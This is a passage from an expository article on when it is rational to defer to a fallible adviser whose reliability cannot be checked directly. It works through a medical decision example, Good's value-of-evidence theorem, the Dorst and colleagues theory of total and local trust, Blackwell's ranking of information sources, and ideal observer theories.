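# Trusting a source that is not omniscient: deference to advisers whose reliability cannot be checked directly

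## What deferring to a source involves, and what can be checked

Deferring to a source means letting its opinion settle, or strongly shape, one's own belief or decision. The source may be a person, an instrument or a computer system, and it can be called an adviser when its opinion concerns a particular decision. Patients defer to surgeons, drivers to mechanics, ministers to forecasters, and more and more people to AI systems. People usually ask a source because it knows more about the matter than they do, which also makes its answer hard for them to check.

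*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the standard philosophical statement of the situation. A layperson, B, believes something because B has good reasons to think that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. B has not done the research, may lack the training or talent to do it, cannot evaluate its results, and may not even understand them. Hardwig holds that B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. Experts also depend on other experts in this way. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle-physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.

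None of this requires A to be always right. Hardwig ties expertise to sustained, relevant inquiry and leaves open whether the expert's views are true. He claims only that, where inquiry helps at all, the expert is less likely to be mistaken than the layperson. Omniscience, or knowing every truth, is then only a limiting case for measuring partial knowledge. A small decision problem illustrates how far a source can fall short of omniscience and still be useful.

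### A patient, an operation and a fallible adviser

A patient has a 25% credence (degree of confidence, expressed as a probability) that they have a certain disease. An operation is worth +10 to the patient if the disease is present and −5 if it is absent, and doing nothing is worth 0. With credence p, the expected value of operating is 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5, which is positive only when p is above 1/3. At 25% it is −1.25, so the patient should decline the operation.

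*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a general form of this rule for medicine. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Here B is 10 and H is 5, which gives 1/3 again. But how much these outcomes matter depends on the patient, and a specialist in the disease has no special knowledge of that. The paper therefore adds a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Someone who rates a needless operation at −10, which makes H 10, should want a credence of 1/2 before agreeing to one.

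Now suppose the patient consults an adviser who is right 90% of the time, whether or not the disease is present. A source's reliability is how often it is right on a stated class of questions, so the adviser's 90% on this disease, in patients like this one, implies nothing about the adviser's reliability on another disease.

Of 1,000 such patients, 250 have the disease. The adviser says "yes" to 225 of them and "no" to the other 25. The adviser also says "yes" to 75 of the 750 patients who don't have the disease. So 300 patients hear "yes", and 225 of them have the disease. A "yes" should therefore raise a patient's credence from 25% to 75%, well past the threshold. A "no" should lower it to 25 in 700, or about 3.6%.

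With probability 0.3 the patient hears "yes" and has an operation whose expected value is 15 × 0.75 − 5, or 6.25; otherwise the patient declines and gets 0. Before the patient hears it, the advice therefore has an expected value of 0.3 × 6.25, or 1.875. An all-knowing adviser would send exactly the 250 sick patients to surgery, for an expected value of 0.25 × 10, or 2.5. The fallible adviser's advice is worth three quarters as much. Missed cases account for 0.25 of the 0.625 difference, and needless operations for 0.375.

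The three-quarters figure depends on these stakes and is not a general discount for a 90% source. If the needless operation is scored at −10, the share falls to 60%. If it is scored at −30, the threshold rises to 75%, which a "yes" only just reaches, so the adviser is worth nothing. The adviser's knowledge of other subjects doesn't affect any of these figures.

When a 90% adviser says "yes", the patient has a 75% chance of having the disease. An adviser who told these patients "90%" would be badly calibrated. Good calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the things called 70% likely happen. Well-calibrated advice may still not be useful. An adviser who told every one of the 1,000 patients "25%" would be perfectly calibrated but would never change a decision.

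### When the reliability is itself in doubt

The arithmetic so far assumes the patient knows that the adviser is 90% reliable, which patients seldom know. Suppose instead that the adviser may be a coin-flipper, who says "yes" half the time regardless of the disease. The patient must then be more than 25% confident that the adviser is the real expert before a "yes" should change the decision. At exactly 25%, the adviser's average reliability is 60%, and a "yes" raises the patient's credence in the disease only to 1/3.

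| Confidence that the adviser is the expert | Credence in the disease after a "yes" | Worth of the advice | Worth if the patient first learns who the adviser is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 33% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 44% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 57% | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 100% | 75% | 1.88 | 1.88 |

In the last column, the patient can find out in advance whether the adviser is an expert or a coin-flipper, and follows only the expert. The expert's knowledge is the same in every row, so all the variation comes from what the patient knows about the expert. At 25%, learning which kind of adviser this is raises the value of the advice from zero to nearly half a unit.

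The advice never has negative value in this table, which follows from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. For someone who maximises expected utility and updates on what they learn, looking at free evidence before choosing is always at least as good as choosing without it. Looking first is strictly better unless the same choice would be best whatever the evidence showed. A patient who is only 10% confident in the adviser would decline the operation after either answer, so the consultation adds nothing.

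But Good's proof calculates the gain using the listener's own probabilities. A patient who mistakes a coin-flipper for the expert will have the operation after every "yes" and, by the true odds, can expect to lose 0.625, which is worse than not asking. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who anticipated Good in 1931, gave two arguments that separate actual gains from expected ones. Her first, as Torsell reconstructs it, shows that more evidence brings greater actual gains if the probabilities guiding the choice equal the real frequencies. Her second drops that assumption and shows only that more evidence increases the gains the bettor expects. A patient who defers wants an actual gain, but without some check on the adviser, the patient can rely only on the second argument.

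The calculation above treats the adviser's "yes" as evidence of disease, which Hardwig would not. On his account, B's reasons show that A knows what A is talking about, and only A's reasons bear on whether the claim is true. This difference matters less than it seems to, since Hardwig allows that the dispute is partly about the word "evidence" and that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. The calculation reflects that dependence, because the "yes" leaves the probability of disease unchanged if the adviser's reasons are no better than a coin toss.

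### Checking the answer

A patient who doubts the advice might test the answer itself, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the burden of testing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two probability thresholds: a doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test only in between. Suppose a flawless test has a burden equivalent to 1 unit for the patient. With the stakes of the example, testing is worthwhile at credences between 10% and 80%. After the 90% adviser's "no", the patient's credence is below 4%, so the patient should accept the answer. After a "yes", it is 75%, so the patient should take the test, though testing is only slightly better than going ahead without it (6.5 against 6.25). If the burden is more than 1.25 units, the patient does better to go ahead on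 the adviser's word.

Beyond a certain point, the verification limit, the person advised cannot tell whether an answer is right without unacceptable effort or expense. Answers vary greatly in how hard they are to check.

- Some can be checked at once. A person who could never have found the solution to an equation can often substitute it back in and see that it works.
- Others can be checked later, as tomorrow shows whether today's weather forecast was right. The check comes too late for the decision at hand, but it builds a record.
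- Others again can be checked only at great cost. The data for Hardwig's physics article took about 50 physicists perhaps 50 person-years to collect.
- Some can never be checked. A patient who has the operation and recovers will not find out whether recovery would have come anyway.

Economists sort goods in a similar way. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish search goods such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods such as wine, whose quality buyers learn through use. Credence goods are harder to judge ("credence" here does not refer to probability). *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines them as goods and services where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. A driver may still be able to check whether a repair was needless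 by inspecting the part the mechanic replaced. Similarly, a laboratory can examine tissue after an operation and show that a diagnosis of disease was wrong, but a missed disease comes to light only if it later shows itself.

### Checking the source

A patient who cannot check an adviser's answer can try to check the adviser instead. Verifying an answer settles one decision and requires no judgment of the adviser, whereas what the patient learns about the adviser applies to every later question that really is of the same kind.

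Hardwig is pessimistic about how well a layperson can judge an expert alone. Good questions will expose the more obvious quacks, but to confirm that a doctor is incompetent, one would generally have to know what doctors know. He recommends asking other doctors, but points out that this extends the layperson's reliance on experts. In everyday testimony too, hearers typically cannot feasibly check a speaker's reliability or sincerity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006). Hardwig argues that even a lesser expert, chosen by mistake, will have a better opinion than the layperson's own. That holds if the person chosen is an expert of some sort, but it doesn't help a patient who cannot rule out the coin-flipper. In that example, the decision depends on whether confidence in the adviser is above or below 25%.

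The answer itself is always available as evidence about the adviser. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examines how beliefs about a source and beliefs about its message affect each other. In the patient's case, the expert says "yes" to 30% of such patients and the coin-flipper to 50%, so a "yes" is mild evidence that the adviser is the coin-flipper. A patient who began 50% confident that the adviser was the expert should drop to 37.5%, even while becoming more confident of having the disease. People seem to reason somewhat like this. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how participants revise their view of a source as its reports come in, and the results supported a formal model with this structure. One problem with the method is that the patient has to judge the adviser using the same opinions that the patient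 hoped the adviser would correct.

Reliability also depends on both knowledge and honesty, which a single percentage does not separate. An adviser may not know the answer, or may know it and say something else. Suppose a surgeon can tell the sick from the healthy 90% of the time, but earns a fee for each operation and recommends surgery to everybody. Patients who trust the 90% will all have the operation, at an expected value of −1.25 each, twice the loss from following the honest coin-flipper. Even strong evidence of the surgeon's competence would not reveal the problem. Hardwig therefore makes an exception to his rule of deference for signs of bias or bad faith. He adds that such charges matter more from a layperson than from a colleague, because colleagues can test the argument and need not care about the motive.

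### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over how much a source must know. On one view, it need only know what bears on the choice, and trust can be limited in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after a daughter. Critics reply that nobody can determine in advance what bears on a choice. A third view focuses on the listener, who must have evidence about the source that a layperson can judge. The same encyclopedia's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes a similar dispute over everyday testimony, between "conservatives", who demand more of the hearer, and "liberals", who demand less.

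Philosophers who think deference is justified disagree about whether the expert's opinion should replace the listener's own reasons or be weighed with them. The other disputes are more practical, and the patient's example raises most of them. A source's knowledge may not be enough if it has aims of its own, such as a surgeon's interest in earning a fee. It is unclear whether a source that has been reliable on answers someone could check will also be reliable on answers no one can. A person who knows less than the source may still be able to test its answers, and experiments have studied how well people tell good advice from bad when they have no such test. Hardwig's standing remedy is to ask another expert, but where an AI system knows more than any available human, the second opinion may have to come from another AI system, which may have the same faults.

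## The view that a source need know only what bears on the choice

People take a forecaster's word about tomorrow's rain without caring whether she is any good at picking shares. If they are right, a source can be useful while knowing very little, and people can limit their trust to the subjects it knows about. The most exact defence of this view comes from a theory of deference. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that a listener defers to an expert when, for any decision, the listener would rather use the expert's credences than their own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert supplies only the probabilities, and the listener's own preferences determine what each outcome is worth.

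An "expert" here can be a person, one's own evidence, or the objective chances of a roulette wheel. Dorst and colleagues begin with global trust, which is deference on every question, and later narrow it to local trust, which is deference on stated questions. The global case matters because it rules out the two most popular accounts of deference, both of which require the listener to copy the expert in some way.

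### Copying the expert's credences

The simplest account is a principle called Reflection. On the supposition that the expert has a certain set of credences, the listener should have the same ones:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

Here π is the listener's credences, P is the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ is any particular set of credences the expert might have. If the expert turns out to be 70% confident of rain, the listener should be too.

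Reflection fails for modest experts, who are less than certain that their own opinions deserve deference. Suppose a patient wants to defer to whichever of two doctors, Ann and Ben, is better informed. Ann is better informed, but she is only 70% confident of it. Under Reflection, on the supposition that Ann is the expert, the patient must adopt all of Ann's credences, including her 70% credence that she is the expert. But on that same supposition, the patient must be 100% confident that Ann is the expert. No coherent set of credences can meet both demands, so nobody who follows Reflection can defer to an expert who might be modest. Dorst and colleagues take this as a refutation of Reflection, since people clearly can defer to someone who has doubts about their own judgment.

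Reflection also limits how a listener can combine two experts' opinions. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, describes a proof by Dmitri Gallow that a listener cannot reflect each of two experts, think that they might disagree, and plan to split the difference in a fixed proportion when they do. Snow Zhang extended the result to any plan to adopt a credence strictly between theirs, provided that the experts' credences can take only finitely many values. A listener can reflect both experts by always siding with the same one, but the other's opinion is then redundant once the listener has heard both.

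The usual repair is New Reflection. The listener adopts the credences the expert would have after learning that they are the expert's:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ)

If Ann learned that she was the expert, she would become certain of it, so the conflict disappears. The repair makes sense because the supposition contains information that a modest expert lacks, and the listener should let the expert take that information into account.

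But New Reflection is too permissive. Dorst and colleagues use an example with two possibilities, to each of which the listener gives 50%. Whichever is true, the expert is 20% confident of it and 80% confident of the other. The expert therefore favours the falsehood in either case, and the listener knows this. Dorst and colleagues call such a source an anti-expert.

The listener nonetheless satisfies New Reflection. The expert has a credence of 20% in a only if a is true. If the expert learned that these were their own credences, they would conclude that a is true, and so would the listener. New Reflection requires only that the two agree about what follows from the expert's having those opinions. It places almost no constraint on how the listener regards the opinions the expert actually holds.

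The problem appears once the listener has a decision to make. Suppose the listener must bet on a or b, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The anti-expert would always pick the losing bet, so letting it choose guarantees a loss of 1. The listener can expect to break even by picking either bet unaided.

### Handing over the decision

Dorst and colleagues turn this complaint into a definition, which they call Value. A decision problem is a finite set of options, each with a payoff in every possibility. The expert's recommendation is whichever option has the highest expected payoff by the expert's credences. The listener values the expert if, for every decision problem, the listener expects following the recommendation to yield at least as high a payoff as any option the listener could choose alone.

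The anti-expert fails this test, but a modest expert can pass it. Suppose the expert in the example is instead 90% confident of a if a is true, and 80% confident of b if b is true. This expert is still modest, because in either case they leave some room for the possibility in which their credences are different. But they are always nearer to the truth than a listener at 50%, and would win the bet every time.

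Value is therefore weaker than Reflection and stronger than New Reflection. Dorst and colleagues show that if a listener is about to adopt the expert's credences but doesn't value them, a bookmaker can offer one set of bets before the change and another after it that together guarantee the listener a loss, even if the listener chooses sensibly each time. No such bets exist if the listener does value the expert's credences. The proof requires the bets to have fixed terms. If the price of a bet may vary with the expert's credence, some modest experts who satisfy Value can still lead the listener into a loss.

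Checking Value directly would mean going through every possible decision. Dorst and colleagues replace it with a condition on estimates, Total Trust:

E<sub>π</sub>(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

X is any quantity, such as the inches of rain next week or the payoff of a bet. E(X) is the expert's estimate of it, E<sub>π</sub> is the listener's estimate, and t is any number. If the listener learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, the listener's estimate must also be at least t. The same must hold for "at most", though this adds nothing in the global case, since t and X can be anything.

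Modesty no longer causes a contradiction under Total Trust. If the listener learns that the expert's confidence in a claim meets any given threshold, the listener's own confidence must meet it too, but it may be higher. So a patient who learns that the expert is at least 70% confident that Ann is the expert may become 100% confident of it.

The paper's central theorem is that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. An example shows why Value requires Total Trust. Suppose the listener, on learning that the expert values a painting at $100 or more, would still expect it to sell for only $90. The listener can have either the painting or $95 in cash, and all the expert's other possible valuations are below $95. The expert will choose the painting only when valuing it at $100 or more, which the listener expects would mean giving up $95 for $90. The listener would therefore rather take the cash than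 let the expert choose, so Value fails. Dorst and colleagues prove the converse with a longer argument, showing that whenever the listener would rather make a decision than leave it to the expert, Total Trust fails for some quantity.

The reference to quantities matters because the same idea applied only to the probabilities of propositions (including conditional probabilities) is not equivalent to Value. Dorst had earlier proposed this narrower principle and conjectured that it was equivalent. In a counterexample, the listener gives three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and trusts the expert at every threshold of probability. A bet pays 29 in the first possibility and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The listener expects to lose 0.26 on it and wants to refuse, but the expert would accept it, expecting to gain at least 0.3 whichever of the candidate opinions the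 expert holds.

### Accuracy, and what the expert must be like

Dorst and colleagues confirm the natural thought that people hand over decisions to an expert because they expect the expert to be more accurate. They prove that a listener totally trusts an expert's estimate of some quantity exactly when the listener expects it to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable way of scoring estimates. A score is reasonable if people expect their own estimate to do better on it than any other particular number. Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a more direct proof for global trust, using a measure due to Jason Konek that ties accuracy closely to decisions. The measure counts the gambles that someone wrongly regards as acceptable or unacceptable, weighting each by the amount at stake.

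The word "every" is essential, because expecting an expert to be more accurate on average doesn't justify deferring to them on every bet. Dorst and colleagues describe a listener who gives three possibilities 40%, 10% and 50%. The expert is 90% confident of the first possibility if either the first or the second is true, and 40% confident of it if the third is true. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a credence and the truth, the listener expects an error of 0.165 from the expert and 0.24 from their own credence. But when the expert says 90%, the listener thinks the chance is only 80%. If a bet on the first possibility wins 15 or loses 85, the expert would take it when 90% confident, and the listener would expect to lose 2.5 by letting the expert decide.

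Another of their theorems describes which experts a listener can value. Each set of credences that the expert might have must be an average of two things: what those credences would become on learning that they were the expert's, and the other credences that they treat as possibly the expert's. The listener's own credences must also be an average of the candidates. The two-possibility examples illustrate both conditions:

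- The good modest expert's 90% in a lies between 100%, which is where it would go on learning that it was the expert's, and the 20% that the expert would have if b were true.
- The anti-expert's 20% in a does not lie between 100% and 80%, so no listener who leaves that opinion open can value the anti-expert.
- A listener who is already 95% confident of a cannot value even the good expert, whose credence in a is never above 90%. Such a listener would accept some bets on a that the expert would always turn down.

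An expert can therefore deserve one listener's deference and not another's, even if both agree about everything the expert might say.

### Trusting a source on one question

Most deference outside philosophy is local. Dorst and colleagues give the example of deferring to the election forecaster Nate Silver about who will win but not about the weather. They treat a question as a partition, which divides the possibilities into groups so that each possibility falls in exactly one. "Will it rain tomorrow?" divides them into two groups, and "How many inches will fall?" divides them more finely. A listener values an expert on a question if the listener would let the expert make every decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer. Totally trusting an expert on a question means trusting their estimate of every quantity that the answer determines. The expert may be ignorant of everything else,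 or hold absurd opinions about it.

This formalizes the claim that a source only needs to know what bears on the choice. The blog post *Local Trust*, based on the paper, illustrates it with Alice, a forecaster who only ever gives one of four probabilities of rain. The figures below are illustrative and differ slightly from the post's. They show what the listener believes about 100 typical days.

| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Days with rain | Chance of rain, given her forecast |
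|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 44 | 13 | about 30% |
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Before hearing Alice, the listener is 40% confident of rain. When she says 75%, the listener moves only to 70%, which violates Reflection. But Total Trust still holds for rain. On the 36 days when Alice gives at least 75%, it rains 27 times, which is exactly 75%. On the 64 days when she gives at most 25%, it rains 13 times, or about 20%. Total Trust also holds at the other thresholds.

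Suppose the listener can take a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of rain is above 72%. A listener deciding alone, with a credence of 40%, declines and gets nothing. Alice would take the bet whenever she says 75% or 100%. She would win on 27 days in 100 and lose on 9, for an average gain of $1.08 a day. A listener who hears the forecast and then uses their own credence would bet only when Alice says 100%, for an average gain of $1.68 a day.

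| Bet on rain | Deciding alone | Letting Alice decide | Using one's own credence after hearing her | Knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $28 or lose $72 | $0 | $1.08 | $1.68 | $11.20 |
| Win $50 or lose $50 | $0 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $20.00 |
| Win $73 or lose $27 | $13.00 | $17.28 | $18.40 | $29.20 |

At even stakes, Alice's miscalibration does no harm, because 70% and 75% lead to the same decision. It matters only when the threshold for betting falls between her number and the listener's corrected one. Letting Alice decide is never worse than deciding alone, whatever the stakes. Suppose a bet is worth taking above some probability t. On days when Alice would take it, the listener's credence averages at least t, so the listener expects no loss from her acceptances. On days when she would refuse it, the listener's credence averages at most t, so the listener expects to miss nothing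 by her refusals.

A reader of *Local Trust* pointed out that the listener seems to know more about Alice's calibration than Alice does. An author agreed, since Alice is an expert on rain but not necessarily on the quality of her own opinions. An adviser can even be much worse calibrated than Alice and still deserve local trust. In the author's example, a listener starts out 50% confident of rain and hears a forecaster who says either 60% or 40%. The listener will be certain of rain if she says 60% and certain of no rain if she says 40%. This forecaster is massively underconfident, but anyone at 50% would do better to bet with her credences than with their own, and someone who knew how to read her would gain the most.

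Another comment on the post objected that the rain example isn't local, since it involves only the rain and Alice's forecasts. The reply was that local trust directly constrains only how the listener responds to learning that Alice's credence in rain is at least, or at most, some number. It doesn't require deference on the many other propositions that combine the weather with her forecasts. For example, a further bet has the same stakes of $28 and $72 but is called off unless Alice says 75%. Alice would accept it when her credence is 75%, but the listener thinks the chance of rain on those days is 70% and would expect an average loss of $0.60 from letting her. The bet lies outside the question on which the listener trusts her, because its payoff depends on what Alice says as well as on whether it rains.

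Global trust would also cover this bet. If a bet counts only when the expert gives a particular number, any gap between that number and the listener's corrected one is a reason not to let the expert decide. For an expert who is certain of their own standing, global Value therefore reduces to Reflection, while local Value does not. Dorst and colleagues developed their account for modest experts, but it is also useful for ordinary experts who know about only some things.

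The local theory is less complete than the global one. Dorst and colleagues proved that valuing an expert on a question implies totally trusting them on it, and conjectured that total trust also implies valuing. Molinari's later proof deals with global trust and does not settle this conjecture. The conjecture holds for yes-or-no questions. Someone choosing among several bets on rain moves to a bolder one each time their credence passes some threshold, and a listener who trusts the expert at every threshold expects no loss from any of these moves. *U-Calibration* (2023), a paper on forecasting for unknown decision-makers, gives a related result that any bounded proper scoring rule for a single probability breaks down into simple V-shaped rules, each with one threshold. Choices that depend on a question with three or more answers don't generally break down into single thresholds, so the same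 argument does not apply to them.

"Local" and "global" also have another meaning in this literature. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow calls deference local if the listener matches the expert's credence in each proposition separately, and global if the listener matches the expert's credences given the whole set of them. He proves that the two differ only for a very odd kind of expert. For some group of possibilities arranged in a circle, this expert always gives half their credence to the actual possibility and half to the next. He concludes that philosophers can ignore this difference, but his result doesn't apply to the difference between trusting Alice about rain and trusting her about everything.

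### Hearing a source and ranking sources

In each row of the table of bets, hearing Alice and then using one's own credence does at least as well as either alternative. Good's theorem on free evidence explains why this strategy cannot do worse than deciding alone. The theorem does not depend on trust; for example, a listener who knows that a source is an anti-expert can bet against it and win every time.

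Trust matters when the listener has to follow the source's opinion as it stands. A listener may have delegated the decision and never hear the forecast, or may not know how often it rains when Alice says 75%. Either way, the listener cannot correct 75% to 70%, and can only choose between Alice's credence and their own earlier one. It is disputed whether a listener who could make such corrections should, since on some views an authority's opinion ought to replace the listener's reasoning altogether.

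Good compared having some evidence with having none. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every decision. In Weatherson's statement of the result, a source divides the possibilities into groups and reports which group contains the truth. One source refines another if each of its groups falls inside one of the other's. A forecaster who reliably announces "dry", "drizzle" or "downpour" refines one who announces only "wet" or "dry".

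Blackwell proved that if one source refines another, following the first is at least as good in expectation as following the second, whatever the decision and the listener's initial credences. He also proved that if the first does not refine the second, the second is better for some decision and some initial credences. In most pairs, neither source refines the other. For example, a forecaster who reports only rain and one who reports only wind cannot be ranked in general, and a farmer may reasonably prefer the first while a sailor prefers the second.

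An omniscient source refines every other source, so none beats it on any decision. Any less informed source does worse on some decision, but the listener may never face that decision. If someone cares only about staying dry and wants to know only whether to carry an umbrella, a source that always correctly says "wet" or "dry" is worth exactly as much to them as an omniscient one. In the medical example, an adviser who could always tell whether the patient had the one disease would give the patient the full 2.5 units.

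Blackwell also assumed that a source always knows exactly what evidence it has. Without that assumption, more information can make a source less useful. Weatherson gives an example with three equally likely possibilities and a bet that pays 3 in the first, pays 9 in the second, and loses 6 in the third. With no information, the bet is worth taking, because its expected value is 2.

| Truth | What the better-informed adviser cannot rule out | What the other adviser cannot rule out |
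|---|---|---|
| First (bet pays 3) | First, third | First, second, third |
| Second (bet pays 9) | Second | Second, third |
| Third (bet loses 6) | Third | Third |

The better-informed adviser can rule out at least as much as the other in every case. But if the first possibility is true, the better-informed adviser is left with the first and the third, and so turns down a bet that would have won. Following this adviser is worth 3 on average, while following the other, who takes the bet in the first two cases and declines it in the third, is worth 4. The better-informed adviser goes wrong by not inferring that the first possibility must be true when the third is still open but is not the only one left.

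Both advisers are still better than nothing here. With infinitely many possibilities, an adviser can fail to be better than nothing. In another of Weatherson's examples, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and if that number is x, the adviser learns only that it is at least x. For each number, there is a bet that pays that amount if the truth is higher and loses 1 otherwise. An adviser who learns that the truth is at least 0.6 will pick the bet on 0.6, because it is practically certain to win. But the truth is then exactly 0.6, so the bet loses. The same happens at every number, so following the adviser guarantees a loss of 1.

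Dorst and colleagues proved their theorems for finitely many possibilities, and Weatherson shows that their result also does not always extend to infinite cases. Alice's case, with four forecasts and a yes-or-no question, is finite, so this limitation does not affect it.

### What the listener must already have

The account describes what trust requires of a listener's credences but doesn't explain how the listener comes by them. The listener in the rain example believes that it rains on 70% of the days when Alice says 75%. The whole table of bets depends on beliefs like this, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they are true. *Local Trust* accepts this in its reply about Alice's calibration, which says that whether the conditions for trust hold depends only on the listener's own response to her forecasts, not on whether she is actually calibrated.

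The listener can therefore satisfy every condition and still lose money. Suppose it rains on only half of the days when Alice says 75%. A listener with the beliefs in the table would still prefer to let her decide about the $28 bet, expecting to gain $1.08, but would lose $4.92 on average. The patient who mistakes a coin-flipper for an expert is in the same position. The theorems show that the patient's trust is consistent with the patient's other opinions, which can be true even if the adviser is a quack.

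The theory also assumes that advisers have a precise credence about everything that matters to the decision. Doctors more often say "I'd have the operation" than state a credence, and this advice mixes their view of the facts with a view of what the patient ought to want. Dorst and colleagues' definition of power of attorney rules out this mixing, because the listener's preferences always fix the payoffs. But an adviser with its own aims may not follow those preferences, however accurate its credences are.

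Local trust also requires the listener to know which question the decision depends on. Someone who lets Alice decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors, trusting her only about rain, assumes that the payoff depends only on rain. If high wind would also ruin the day, her accuracy about rain no longer guarantees that she is the better one to decide. The listener must work out the payoffs in each possibility before applying the theory, and critics of the view doubt that anyone who needs the advice can do this.

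## The view that what bears on a choice cannot be marked off in advance

Whether a fact bears on a choice depends on other facts. A patient's habit of drinking grapefruit juice doesn't matter to an operation unless the surgeon plans to prescribe a drug that grapefruit interferes with. Someone who trusts a source only on the relevant facts therefore seems to need much of the knowledge they hoped to get from it. If any fact might matter, only a source that knows everything can be sure it has left out nothing important.

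Moral philosophers came to a version of this conclusion while working on a different problem, which was to say what makes an action right.

### From relevant facts to all facts

According to ideal observer theory, an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951) gave the theory its best-known form. His observer is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, can vividly imagine any situation, and is otherwise a normal person. The observer also knows every non-ethical fact.

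Firth had to leave the ethical facts out of the observer's knowledge, because "right" would otherwise mean "approved by someone who already knows what is right". The same difficulty arises if the observer knows only the facts relevant to the case. The relevant facts are those that help make the action right or wrong, so the definition of "right" would again contain the word it defines. If the observer knows all the non-ethical facts, nobody has to pick out the relevant ones.

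Richard Brandt, who debated the theory with Firth in 1955, favoured a weaker requirement, that the observer be fully informed about the case being judged. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes Brandt's list of the merits of Firth's theory, which includes a satisfactory analysis of ethical relevance. On such a theory, a fact is relevant if knowing it would change the observer's reaction. This suggests a way out of the circle, because "would change the reaction" can be defined without the word "right".

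In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker describes a similar test that Michael Smith took from Bernard Williams. A fact is relevant to an agent if knowing it would dispose the agent to act, given some desire the agent already has. The test is not circular, but it is hard to use, because one generally has to consider a fact to find out whether it would change someone's decision, and nobody can consider a fact that has not occurred to them.

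Testing facts one at a time is also not enough. The patient's medicine and the anaesthetic may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. A surgeon who has checked 20 such facts separately still has 190 pairs to consider, and then the groups of three. Smith's later work describes the ideal agent as omniscient, and Baker sees a good theoretical reason for that. Even a perfectly rational agent will choose badly if ignorant of some fact, and a theory that explains reasons by the agent's choices cannot use "relevant" to say which facts the agent must know.

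This argument is strong against a definition of rightness, but a patient who consults a surgeon is not defining anything, and can say without circularity that the surgeon should know whatever is relevant. The practical problem remains that neither of them may know what is relevant.

Kawall thinks people can usually cope with this problem. To judge an action correctly, they only need to predict the ideal observer's reaction reliably. They can do this without sharing the observer's standpoint, just as someone can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Nobody has given any reason to think that the rightness of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it is conceivable. Kawall also points to admired people such as Dorothy Day, who founded houses of hospitality for the poor in the Depression. Day knew a great deal about poverty, and there is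 no sign that she ever considered the motion of distant comets. He argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks more information would have made such facts matter to her.

He grants that some relevant facts are out of reach, including unforeseeable consequences and the hidden motives of a very good liar, but replies that everyday cases are not typically like this. Yet a source can be right in typical cases and still be dangerous to follow if the exceptions are bad enough. A defence of fallible sources therefore has to account for how much is lost in the exceptions as well as how often they occur.

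### Whether one adviser could take it all in

Other philosophers use an all-knowing adviser to define what is good for a particular person. On these full-information accounts, a person's good is roughly what they would want for themselves if they knew everything about the lives open to them. The adviser is the person's own better-informed self, so there is no worry about whose preferences the advice serves.

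David Sobel, in 1994, and Connie Rosati, in 1995, objected that nobody could have all this information at once. As Baker summarises the point, a fully informed agent could not know what it is like to be surprised or to have a new experience, and so would not be fully informed. Someone deaf from birth, for example, might be deciding whether to have an operation that would let them hear. One adviser may know at first hand what hearing is like, and another may know what it is like never to have heard anything. Someone who has heard cannot go back to never having heard, and someone who gains hearing will afterwards remember silence as a person who has heard. Rosati and others added that a person who did have all this information would be so unlike the original person that their wishes might no longer bear on what the original person should do.

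Baker argues that a perfectly rational, omniscient agent is impossible for another reason. Such an agent would already know with certainty, from evidence such as the state of its brain and the laws governing it, everything it was going to do, without deliberating. But it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to do something if one is already certain, on such grounds, of doing it. An omniscient agent could therefore never rationally decide anything. Baker is arguing against theories that explain all practical reasons by what an omniscient agent would do or advise.

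If these objections are right, omniscience cannot be a condition for trusting an adviser, since no adviser could meet it. But they do little to reassure the patient, who is worried about interactions between medicines. A surgeon could know every one of those without knowing what it is like to be surprised. The objection from Sobel and Rosati is more useful for choices that depend on what an outcome would be like to live with. For those choices, several advisers who have each lived with one outcome may be better than one adviser who has studied them all.

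### Believing an expert and following a recommendation

Some facts outside an expert's field are about the listener. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett (2022) distinguishes epistemic trust, believing something because the expert says it is so, from recommendation trust, believing that one should do something because the expert says one should. He argues that a listener can have good reason for the first but not the second.

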